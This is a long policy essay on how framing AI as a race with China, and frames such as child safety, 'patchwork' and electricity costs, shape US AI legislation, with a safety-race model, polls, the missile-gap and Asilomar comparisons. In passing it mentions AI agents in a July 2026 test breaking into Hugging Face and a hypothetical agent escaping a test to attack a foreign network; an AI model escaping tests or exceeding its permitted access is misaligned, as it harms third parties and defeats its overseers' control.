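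Teams stop cutting safety when the expected loss from another small cut equals the expected gain. With *n* teams, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/µ. The loss is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The two are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), which here is 1/2.

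At that point both teams have given up safety, and each still wins half the time. But the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

If enmity is 0.5 instead, the formula gives full precautions and no disasters, but that result depends on the teams' ignorance. The table gives the risk of disaster for the same two teams when they know more.

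| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column but removes it only in the first. Countries know something about their own and each other's AI, so the last two columns are probably more realistic.

Framing AI as a race with China can raise enmity, because enmity depends on what leaders think would happen if the other side won. Vice President Vance has worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and the investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. A leader who believes these claims will put enmity, *e*, close to 1.

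One side's belief that it is in a race may be enough to start one. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the first column of the table can also be calculated for teams whose enmity differs. If enmity is 1 for one team and 0.5 for the other, their safety levels settle at about 0.68 and 0.78, and the risk of disaster is about 28%. The less hostile team would have taken full safety precautions if its rival had been no more hostile than itself. It cuts them because the other team has, and the other team can then cite those cuts as proof that the race was real.

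The model assumes that precautions slow development and that only the first success counts, so it can't be evidence for either claim. It describes what follows if people act on them. If a Chinese victory really would be disastrous for the United States, high enmity would be accurate, and talking about AI differently would not remove the danger.

### The missile gap

American politicians have based an arms race on false information before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, analysts using photographs from new spy satellites had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

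In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. The next month Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes anyway. The missile-gap frame apparently continued to influence policy after officials had stopped believing the figures behind it, though Kennedy also had strategic reasons to want missiles that could survive a first strike. The Soviet Union later built up its own force and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. Its leaders had other motives too, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, so the false gap was at most one cause of the Soviet lead.

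Many Americans now hold a similar belief about AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% think China is more advanced in developing AI, 12% think the United States is, and 33% aren't sure. A year earlier, the Action Plan had said that the United States led in data centres, computing hardware and models. The comparison with the missile gap is imperfect, because American officials who use the race frame mostly say that their country is ahead and must stay there, so their policy doesn't depend on a belief that China is winning.

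How long officials would let a slowdown last may depend on how large they think the American lead is. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democratic countries to slow down only as far as preserving that lead allows. Under that rule, the estimated lead sets the longest possible pause. If the lead is twelve months but officials think it is three, they give up nine months that developers could have spent on safety. If they overestimate the lead, they pause for too long and lose it. Officials could count missile launchers by satellite, but they have no comparable way to measure the abilities of a foreign model that its developer hasn't released.

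### What experiments and polls show

The main experiment on this frame is now old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included it in a survey of 2,000 Americans that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents read that leading analysts said an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles.

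- A nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and called for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- A second article quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

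Only the Musk article had a detectable effect. GovAI reports that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, but doesn't state the scale in the text. The nationalist article had no detectable effect on either answer. This doesn't show that the race frame has no effect, because the control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment could measure only what the articles added. The Musk result is also weak, since it was one of six comparisons and the Hawking article, which made the same point about war, had no clear effect.

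People who wanted to invest more in military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation (the correlation between the two answers was −0.05). Campaigners for cooperation may therefore not need to talk people out of competing first.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of the race frame, but polls offer some related evidence. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. The question didn't mention any trade-off. In a poll of 2,702 registered voters described in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them, though they were less supportive than Democrats.

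In an earlier poll by the same firm, a majority also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress. Voters apparently want both safety and the lead, and most choose safety when a pollster makes them choose. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result, though a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for limits on AI paid for that poll. In a real debate, a bill's opponents would also describe the consequences of losing to China more vividly than a pollster does.

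The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. In the seven countries that *Governing Artificial Intelligence* covers, people choosing between hypothetical sets of rules favoured safety over innovation on average. They also favoured international rules over national ones, but people in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, showed no clear preference between them.

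If these polls are right, the race frame gets its influence in Washington less from voters than from officials who believe it and companies that benefit from it.

### Whether the safest technology wins

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others answer the race argument by saying that the safest technology will win. They accept that there is a race and dispute only the claim that safety rules slow a country down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is partly a claim about µ, which sets how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When µ rises from 1 to 2, two teams with maximum enmity and no information take full precautions, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero.

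The Action Plan gives this reply some support. It lists distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk among the reasons hospitals and other large organisations have been slow to adopt AI, and it recommends developing national standards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, gave another version in their testimony at the June 2025 hearing, arguing that modest federal rules would prevent a much harsher reaction after an accident. Beall blamed such a reaction for the state of American nuclear power.

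Consumers don't always choose the safest product, though. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both main American app stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults say they use TikTok, which has faced repeated calls for a shutdown on security grounds.

The reply also weakens the case for regulation. If safe products win on their own, companies already have reason to make them, and Johnson is right that the government needn't intervene. Supporters of regulation can answer that customers can't judge a model's safety without tests and common standards. That answer supports testing and disclosure, but it is a poor argument for stopping the release of a dangerous model that customers like, because most victims of a biological attack carried out with the model's help would not be its customers.

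The reply accepts the premise of a race, which limits the policies it can support. A sponsor who relies on it has to show that each rule helps the United States win, and may have to drop any that doesn't. The reply may still be worth using with colleagues who already think in terms of a race, but there is little sign so far that it has helped pass a law. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a comprehensive proposal earlier in 2026, and WYSO reports that leaders of both parties showed little interest in such efforts.

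Other politicians don't accept the premise. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called in September for immediate action to slow things down and protect people's health, safety and well-being. The polls suggest many voters would agree with him even if an opponent brought up China.

### Chinese responses and the September dialogue

On 14 September 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American debate by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times added that the winner of a race would face the same safety risks as everyone else. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told the newspaper that containing China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside. These criticisms have some merit, but China would also benefit if the United States stopped restricting its access to chips, and Xin objected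 to using AI governance to preserve existing technological advantages. Another expert in the same article did not clearly reject the idea of a contest, insisting that the United States could not hold back China's progress.

Some evidence suggests that the frame has made cooperation harder. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it roughly matches the unequal version of the model, in which one side's hostility weakens the case for precautions on the other side.

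People in China also work on AI risk, though some Americans assume that they don't. At the 2025 hearing Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said he suspected that there was no parallel conversation about risk in China. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a network for AI safety research that Chinese universities and research institutes had launched that February. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan to compare rules for frontier AI. China Focus is careful not to call these contacts cooperation between governments.

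A leader can describe AI as a race and still negotiate. In September 2026, Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Less than two weeks later, on 25 September, the United States announced after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November.

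Neither side promised to limit what it builds. The incident channel could still be useful if an AI agent escapes from a test and attacks a foreign network, because either government could quickly explain that the attack was an accident. But a government that reports such an accident also reveals how capable its AI is. As long as both governments think they are in a race, each has a reason to withhold information from the other.

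## How frames build and break legislative majorities

Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop American states from regulating AI. By early December 2026 no such law had passed. Supporters kept the aim but changed how they described it. They first promised relief from conflicting state rules, then added protection for children and artists, and later for people worried about their electricity bills. The dispute gives some idea of which descriptions bring legislators together and what they give up for each other's votes.

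### Opponents with little in common

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators then turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that supporters said a patchwork of state and local laws was holding back the industry in its competition with China. OpenAI head Sam Altman had told Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

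Opponents mostly talked about the people whom state laws protect. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban would let companies market dangerous products with impunity. Tennessee's country music industry had championed the state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a majority of her fellow Republican governors in defending the states' right to regulate. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, compiled by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes a dockworkers' union on automation and a road-safety group on driverless cars. Their release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 40 state attorneys general, the conservative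 Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents.

These groups could work together because they only had to agree on removing a clause. Sanders didn't have to share the dockworkers' views on automation, and nobody had to write a national rule on chatbots that suited both think tanks.

### The late exemptions

On the last weekend of June, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the ban to five years and listed kinds of laws that states could still enforce, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness.

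The exemptions covered a law only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to the text that Reason quotes. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that this condition probably cancelled the exemptions. If Tennessee used the ELVIS Act against a company whose program imitates a country singer, the company could argue that the Act burdens AI companies disproportionately because it falls almost entirely on them, and a court might well agree. An ordinary fraud law would be safer because it burdens every kind of business. The condition therefore most threatened the laws that states had written specifically for AI, which were the ones Blackburn wanted to save.

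A coalition of more than 130 organisations made the same point about child-safety laws, and Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) quotes her warning that technology companies could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" while federal bills on privacy and online safety keep failing. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Blackburn, Republican Susan Collins and two Democrats then proposed removing the ban. On 1 July the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

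That count overstates how many senators had opposed the ban. Republicans held 53 seats, so if the other 47 senators voted to remove it, four Republicans would make a majority. Blackburn and Collins had sponsored the amendment, Rand Paul opposed the ban as federal overreach, and Josh Hawley had spoken against it for weeks. Once Blackburn changed sides, the ban had probably lost, and its remaining supporters had little reason to defend it in a vote held after four in the morning. Even Cruz voted to remove it, though he claimed it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not changed sides. If he was right, the outcome depended on whether Blackburn, whose state is the home of country music, believed a few words of legal text.

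### Who deserves protection

*Social Construction of Target Populations* (Schneider and Ingram, 1993) offers an explanation of why the opponents talked about children and singers. It argues that legislators treat groups according to their power and how deserving the public thinks they are. The table gives the paper's four types of group, with examples from the AI debate.

| | Seen as deserving | Seen as undeserving |
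|---|---|---|
| **Powerful** | *Advantaged:* small businesses, startups. They get generous benefits and few burdens. | *Contenders:* large technology companies. They get benefits that few people notice and burdens that sound tougher than they are. |
| **Weak** | *Dependents:* children. They get sympathy, but often too little money or protection. | *Deviants:* people who make sexual images of children. They get punishment. |

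Child safety unites the parties because nobody wants to vote against children and few voters want to defend the companies being regulated. Conservatives can describe a chatbot law as support for families, and progressives can describe it as consumer protection. By contrast, a law on catastrophic risk would protect everyone, including people not yet born, but no particular group comes to hearings to ask for it.

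The theory also predicts that laws for children will often be weak, because legislators get credit for naming a popular group and the companies have the lobbyists to work on the details. Opponents of regulation try to move the industry into the advantaged group. In its December 2025 executive order on AI, for example, the White House (2025) complains that differing state laws make compliance harder "particularly for start-ups".

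The theory is less useful for predicting which bills will pass. Legislators usually agree that children deserve protection, but they still have to decide whether social media companies, app stores or parents should provide it.

### The White House adopts the opponents' causes

Republicans tried again to include preemption in the annual defence bill in December 2025, but failed. Trump then signed the executive order, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts under the heading "preventing a patchwork". The order directs the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and the commerce secretary to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws conflict with federal policy. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order also calls for a bill to preempt them.

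The description of that bill had changed since July. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), the order says the future law should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* reports that David Sacks promised not to challenge state laws on children's safety.

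The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) reports that Sacks summed up its priorities as five Cs: child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. Three of these closely match Blackburn's "kids, creators, and conservatives". "Communities" covered worries about electricity costs, and "competitiveness" was the original argument for the ban.

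The legal idea stayed much the same, though. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes a recommendation to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", the test that had helped to defeat the compromise in July. The framework also recommended that states keep their power to protect children and consumers, prevent fraud and decide where data centres go. Without a bill, nobody could tell whether the burden test would limit those powers too.

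### Trading state laws for child safety

In June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine preemption with bills she had long supported. One was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give platforms a duty of care towards minors. Others would require app stores to check users' ages and would protect people from AI copies of their voice or image. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* observes that child safety could give preemption a political path through Congress that it had lacked.

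Reports differ on how much state law the package would have overridden. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) describes a three-year block on state AI regulation, while Blackburn's office said the package would override state laws only on the subjects it covered. Conservative family groups wanted to see the text first. In The Lion's *GOP faces last chance pre-midterms to protect kids online*, Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies says his side would oppose any bill that preempts more than it protects. The article also reports that Meta had dropped its opposition, partly because the package might shift some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. Meta's reversal alarmed one advocate who had worked on KOSA.

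The House passed its own package overwhelmingly on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The package left out KOSA's duty of care, and Casper's *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) quotes Senator Maria Cantwell calling it "worse than doing nothing". She and Richard Blumenthal feared that courts would read the bill as blocking lawsuits against social media companies under state law. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, covering addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

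Neither chamber's package had become law by late 2026 (National Law Review, *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online*, 2026). One narrower bill, by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, still had a chance in November. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, and senators had put it in an amendment to the defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). Child safety was popular enough to win votes in both chambers, but its popularity did not settle who should be liable.

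### The Obernolte–Trahan proposal

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried a different exchange, in which companies would accept federal duties in return for relief from state ones. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes their June draft, the Great American AI Act, as 269 pages long. The draft combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with audits of the leading developers every six months. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats quickly opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

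In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", give developers clear rules and keep the country ahead in AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), states could no longer place new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

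Democrats then won both chambers in the November election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws by making the federal rules a floor instead of a ceiling. She also planned to require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

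| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Senate compromise | Enforcement of AI laws for five years, if they took the money | Laws on children and artists that passed the burden test |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Some broadband money, and possibly lawsuits against them | Child-safety laws, on Sacks's promise |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | Powers over fraud, children, consumers and zoning |
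| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws on AI development, for three years | Laws on other subjects |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in three areas | Protections for minors, and rules for businesses that use AI |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Anything stricter |

The version introduced in July would have left state chatbot laws in place while overriding much of what states might do about catastrophic risk, including new audits like those in Illinois. This is one drawback of the broad coalition of 2025. Each time the sponsors exempted child safety, they gave its campaigners less reason to keep fighting for the laws other groups wanted, though some still do. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.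 But one signatory, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, also argues that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks, while states keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

### Jobs and electricity bills

Messages about jobs did well in the tests described earlier, but legislators have found it harder to build a majority around the issue. The companies that might replace workers with AI include employers in every district, and legislators see many of them as deserving, so protecting workers means burdening a popular group. Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner mostly avoided this problem with a November 2025 bill that would only require employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

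The electricity-cost frame is closer to the child-safety frame, because almost every voter pays for power and only a few companies build the largest data centres. In November 2025 Georgia Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices, after a campaign in which rising bills and data centres were issues. The cost of a much-delayed nuclear plant had also pushed up bills, so the result doesn't show how much voters blamed AI.

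Both frames can also support building data centres faster. Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026) covers the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up approvals for data centres and renewable energy on federal land. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 20 November, with 14 Democrats in favour. On 1 December, Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, told the House that environmental lawsuits were raising the cost of energy, food and housing. Opponents talked about pollution and the rights of Native American tribes instead.

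Even when the electricity frame produces rules for data centres, those rules may do little about dangerous AI. A halt to construction would slow training, but a fairer electricity tariff would not make models safer, because a company that pays for its own power station can train the same model as one that raises its neighbours' bills.

### What a chatbot law does about catastrophe

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, is a good example of a law built on the children frame. It covers companion chatbots, which are programs that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. The table compares the law's text with what a law on catastrophic risk would need.

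| | SB 243 | A law on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer companion chatbots | Developers of the most capable models, even if nobody outside can use them yet |
| Harm | Suicide, sexual content for minors, users who mistake the program for a person | Mass deaths, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control |
| Main duties | A plan for conversations about suicide; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content | Tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft, a way to stop the model, a limit on unsafe releases |
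| Reports | Yearly, on referrals to crisis services | Within hours or days of a serious incident |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | A regulator that can act before the harm, since no company could pay for a disaster afterwards |

SB 243 would not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the law applies to companion chatbots and the agents were taking part in a test. Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets people who suffer harm sue the company. This goes against Schneider and Ingram's prediction that burdens on powerful companies will be hollow. But legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits from an earlier version of the bill.

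On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said he supported the goal but feared that the bill would amount to a total ban for minors. As with SB 1047, the policy tool seems to have mattered more to him than how the problem was framed, since even the most popular frame didn't keep him from vetoing a limit on what companies could release.

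Chatbot laws could prepare the way for laws on catastrophic risk by getting companies used to written plans and outside reporting. In Utah, Fiefia tried to combine the two in one bill, HB 286. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they ran a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use. A state office would have received reports of safety incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House then called it "unfixable" in a letter to the Senate's Republican leader, and it went no further.

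The states' experience so far gives little reason to fear that chatbot laws will replace laws on catastrophic risk. California passed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on chatbots, within weeks of each other. Illinois passed its frontier law in 2026, although there were already many child safety proposals. The fear is more reasonable in Congress, where time is scarcer and the White House has offered child safety measures in exchange for preemption. Under the broad version of the June package, a senator voting to protect children from chatbots would also have been voting to suspend state laws on catastrophic risk for three years.

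### "Patchwork", "woke AI" and "doomers"

"Patchwork" is the most substantive counter-frame in this dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

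A strict national law would end a patchwork of state laws as well as a lax one would, and the 2025 ban was vulnerable because it offered no national rules. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, said it would have stopped states from protecting people "while offering nothing in return". The complaint about a patchwork is also weaker for frontier developers than for other companies, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their text. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a better example of conflicting laws from Matt Schruers, the trade group's head, who said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the data they need to do so. Most of the federal proposals would preserve state protections for minors, so they might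 not remove that conflict.

The "woke AI" frame was meant for Republicans. After the moratorium failed, Cruz blamed "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to use Democratic states' laws to impose their views on AI. He didn't mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed it. The executive order made a more specific claim, that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. In May 2026 Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one based on notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Colorado had already delayed the law after complaints about its cost.

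The White House opposed Fiefia's bill in Utah even though the bill came from a Republican, dealt with safety and children, and had no rule on discrimination. Concern about "woke AI" therefore can't be the only reason the White House objects to state laws.

Calling people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" encourages listeners to dismiss the warning as a matter of temperament. Sacks used the label in August 2025, when he wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" because no company had raced far ahead of the rest. There is no good measure of the label's effect on votes. It hasn't kept catastrophic risk out of Republican bills. Obernolte made addressing that risk a stated purpose of the FRONTIER Act, though he paired it with American leadership and didn't mention extinction.

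### Rival committees in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors on both sides also paid for election advertising. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. The committee wanted a single national policy instead of differing state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards and opposes broad preemption.

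Their early advertisements often focused on issues voters already cared about. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, over his past work at Palantir, which sells software to the federal immigration agency. Public First Action praised Blackburn for her work on children's online safety. A committee that Meta founded for state elections promised to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI, which also suggests that responsibility lies more with parents than with Meta.

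The advertising against Bores shows why it is hard to separate the effect of frames from the effect of money. If it lost him votes, other legislators may have become more careful about regulating AI because they saw that a law like his attracts a well-funded opponent, not because anyone had persuaded voters that regulation was a bad idea.

The national results don't show which frame worked either. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A voter frightened by the break-ins and a voter angry about an electricity bill would both have said yes. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Democrats would probably have gained seats even if nobody had mentioned AI.

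### Frames, money and party interest

The industry's money has not won it the preemption dispute. Its proposal lost 99 to 1 in the Senate in 2025 and failed again with that year's defence bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the trade group had asked him to veto. Money probably helps explain why the proposal keeps coming back, since most proposals that lose so heavily don't return within six months.

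Party interest explains some events better than either money or frames. A Republican White House helped stop a bill in Utah's Republican Senate, despite its promise to protect children. WYSO reported that congressional Democrats had little reason to compromise in September 2026 because they expected to control at least one chamber by January. Trahan published her stricter outline 16 days after the election. It described much the same problem as she had in July, but she no longer needed as many Republican votes in the House. The September warnings about AI may also have influenced her, though they came two months before the outline.

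Frames seem to have mattered most when party loyalty and lobbying conflicted. Blackburn had reasons to side with her president and with Tennessee's musicians and child-safety campaigners, and for a day or so she tried to do both. Framing the issue around children and creators let her oppose the ban in a way that no Republican could easily call disloyal. That framing might not have been enough if Republican governors had not also opposed the ban.

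The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Trahan would have to introduce her revised version as a new bill. Even if united, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to get the 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and at least 11 to override a veto by Trump. Republicans who want to protect state laws on children are plausible partners, but Trahan would have to persuade them that state laws on catastrophic risk are worth protecting too.

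## What followed when a frame won in earlier policy fields

The first AI laws are too recent to show what a winning frame does over ten or twenty years, but much is now known about what followed in three older disputes where one frame won. In 1975, American scientists described genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory safety. In the late 1990s, journalists began to describe the death penalty as a problem of wrongful convictions. After 2001, the federal government described disasters mainly in terms of terrorism.

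### Laboratory safety at Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how they responded. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One kind could make harmless bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours, to DNA that could carry it into new cells. In February 1975 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the experiments.

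People at the time could also have described the subject as a source of biological weapons. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers knew many of those attending were worried about weapons, but kept the topic off the agenda because they feared an alarmist reaction. The reason they gave was that a 1972 treaty already banned such weapons. People could also have described the subject as a question of who should decide. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, wrote to the conference that scientists couldn't regulate the technique wisely alone, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out the letter, but Fredrickson notes that the conference never formally discussed it. Some scientists thought the danger was too small to justify strict rules.

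Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists "ethical and legal concerns" among five subject areas. The conference covered these concerns mostly in an evening with lawyers, who explained regulation and described how an injured laboratory worker might sue. It did not try to settle whether people should alter the genes of their descendants.

Unlike its rivals, the safety frame raised a problem that scientists could address themselves. They could contain dangerous organisms physically, in better laboratories, or biologically, by using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside. Stricter containment could allow riskier experiments. The scientists still argued bitterly about how much containment each experiment needed, and they had little evidence because they had stopped the experiments that might have settled the question. But on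 the last morning only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, adopted it as interim rules.

### What the 1976 guidelines covered

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned the Asilomar agreement into a scale with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and matched kinds of experiment to these levels. They also banned a few experiments, including any that would release the new organisms into the environment. Scientists disputed the details under this frame too. In August 1975, 49 biologists at a workshop had signed a letter complaining that a draft of the guidelines was weaker than the Asilomar agreement.

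The guidelines covered in detail how to do an experiment safely but included little about its purpose. A laboratory could follow them while developing a product that many people would find objectionable. They also bound only institutions that took NIH money, so companies could choose whether to comply. That gap came more from putting NIH in charge than from the frame, since NIH can attach conditions to its grants but doesn't regulate industry.

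The institution was also chosen before Asilomar. Berg's committee asked NIH to write guidelines in July 1974, seven months before the meeting. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who argues that the organisers designed the meeting to support that decision and so had to exclude questions about military, industrial and medical uses. The dates fit the first part of her argument, but they aren't enough to establish what the organisers intended.

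Defenders of the narrow agenda say that nothing else would have worked. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) republished an article by the organiser of a reunion held 25 years after the conference. The reunion brought many of the original leaders together with historians, ethicists and officials, who broadly agreed that the original conference had succeeded only because it kept to safety. Some of them were judging their own work, but Fredrickson's account supports them. The scientists barely finished in three and a half days even though they discussed only safety, and they had no authority to settle anything about weapons.

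Critics can answer that the excluded questions came back. For about five years, the research faced angry town meetings, bills in Congress and attempts to stop it in court. In 1977 an interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted raising the alarm, and he replied, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do" (Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*). But much of the anger was about safety, and about scientists having judged it for everyone else. Inviting more people might have done more to prevent that anger than adding topics.

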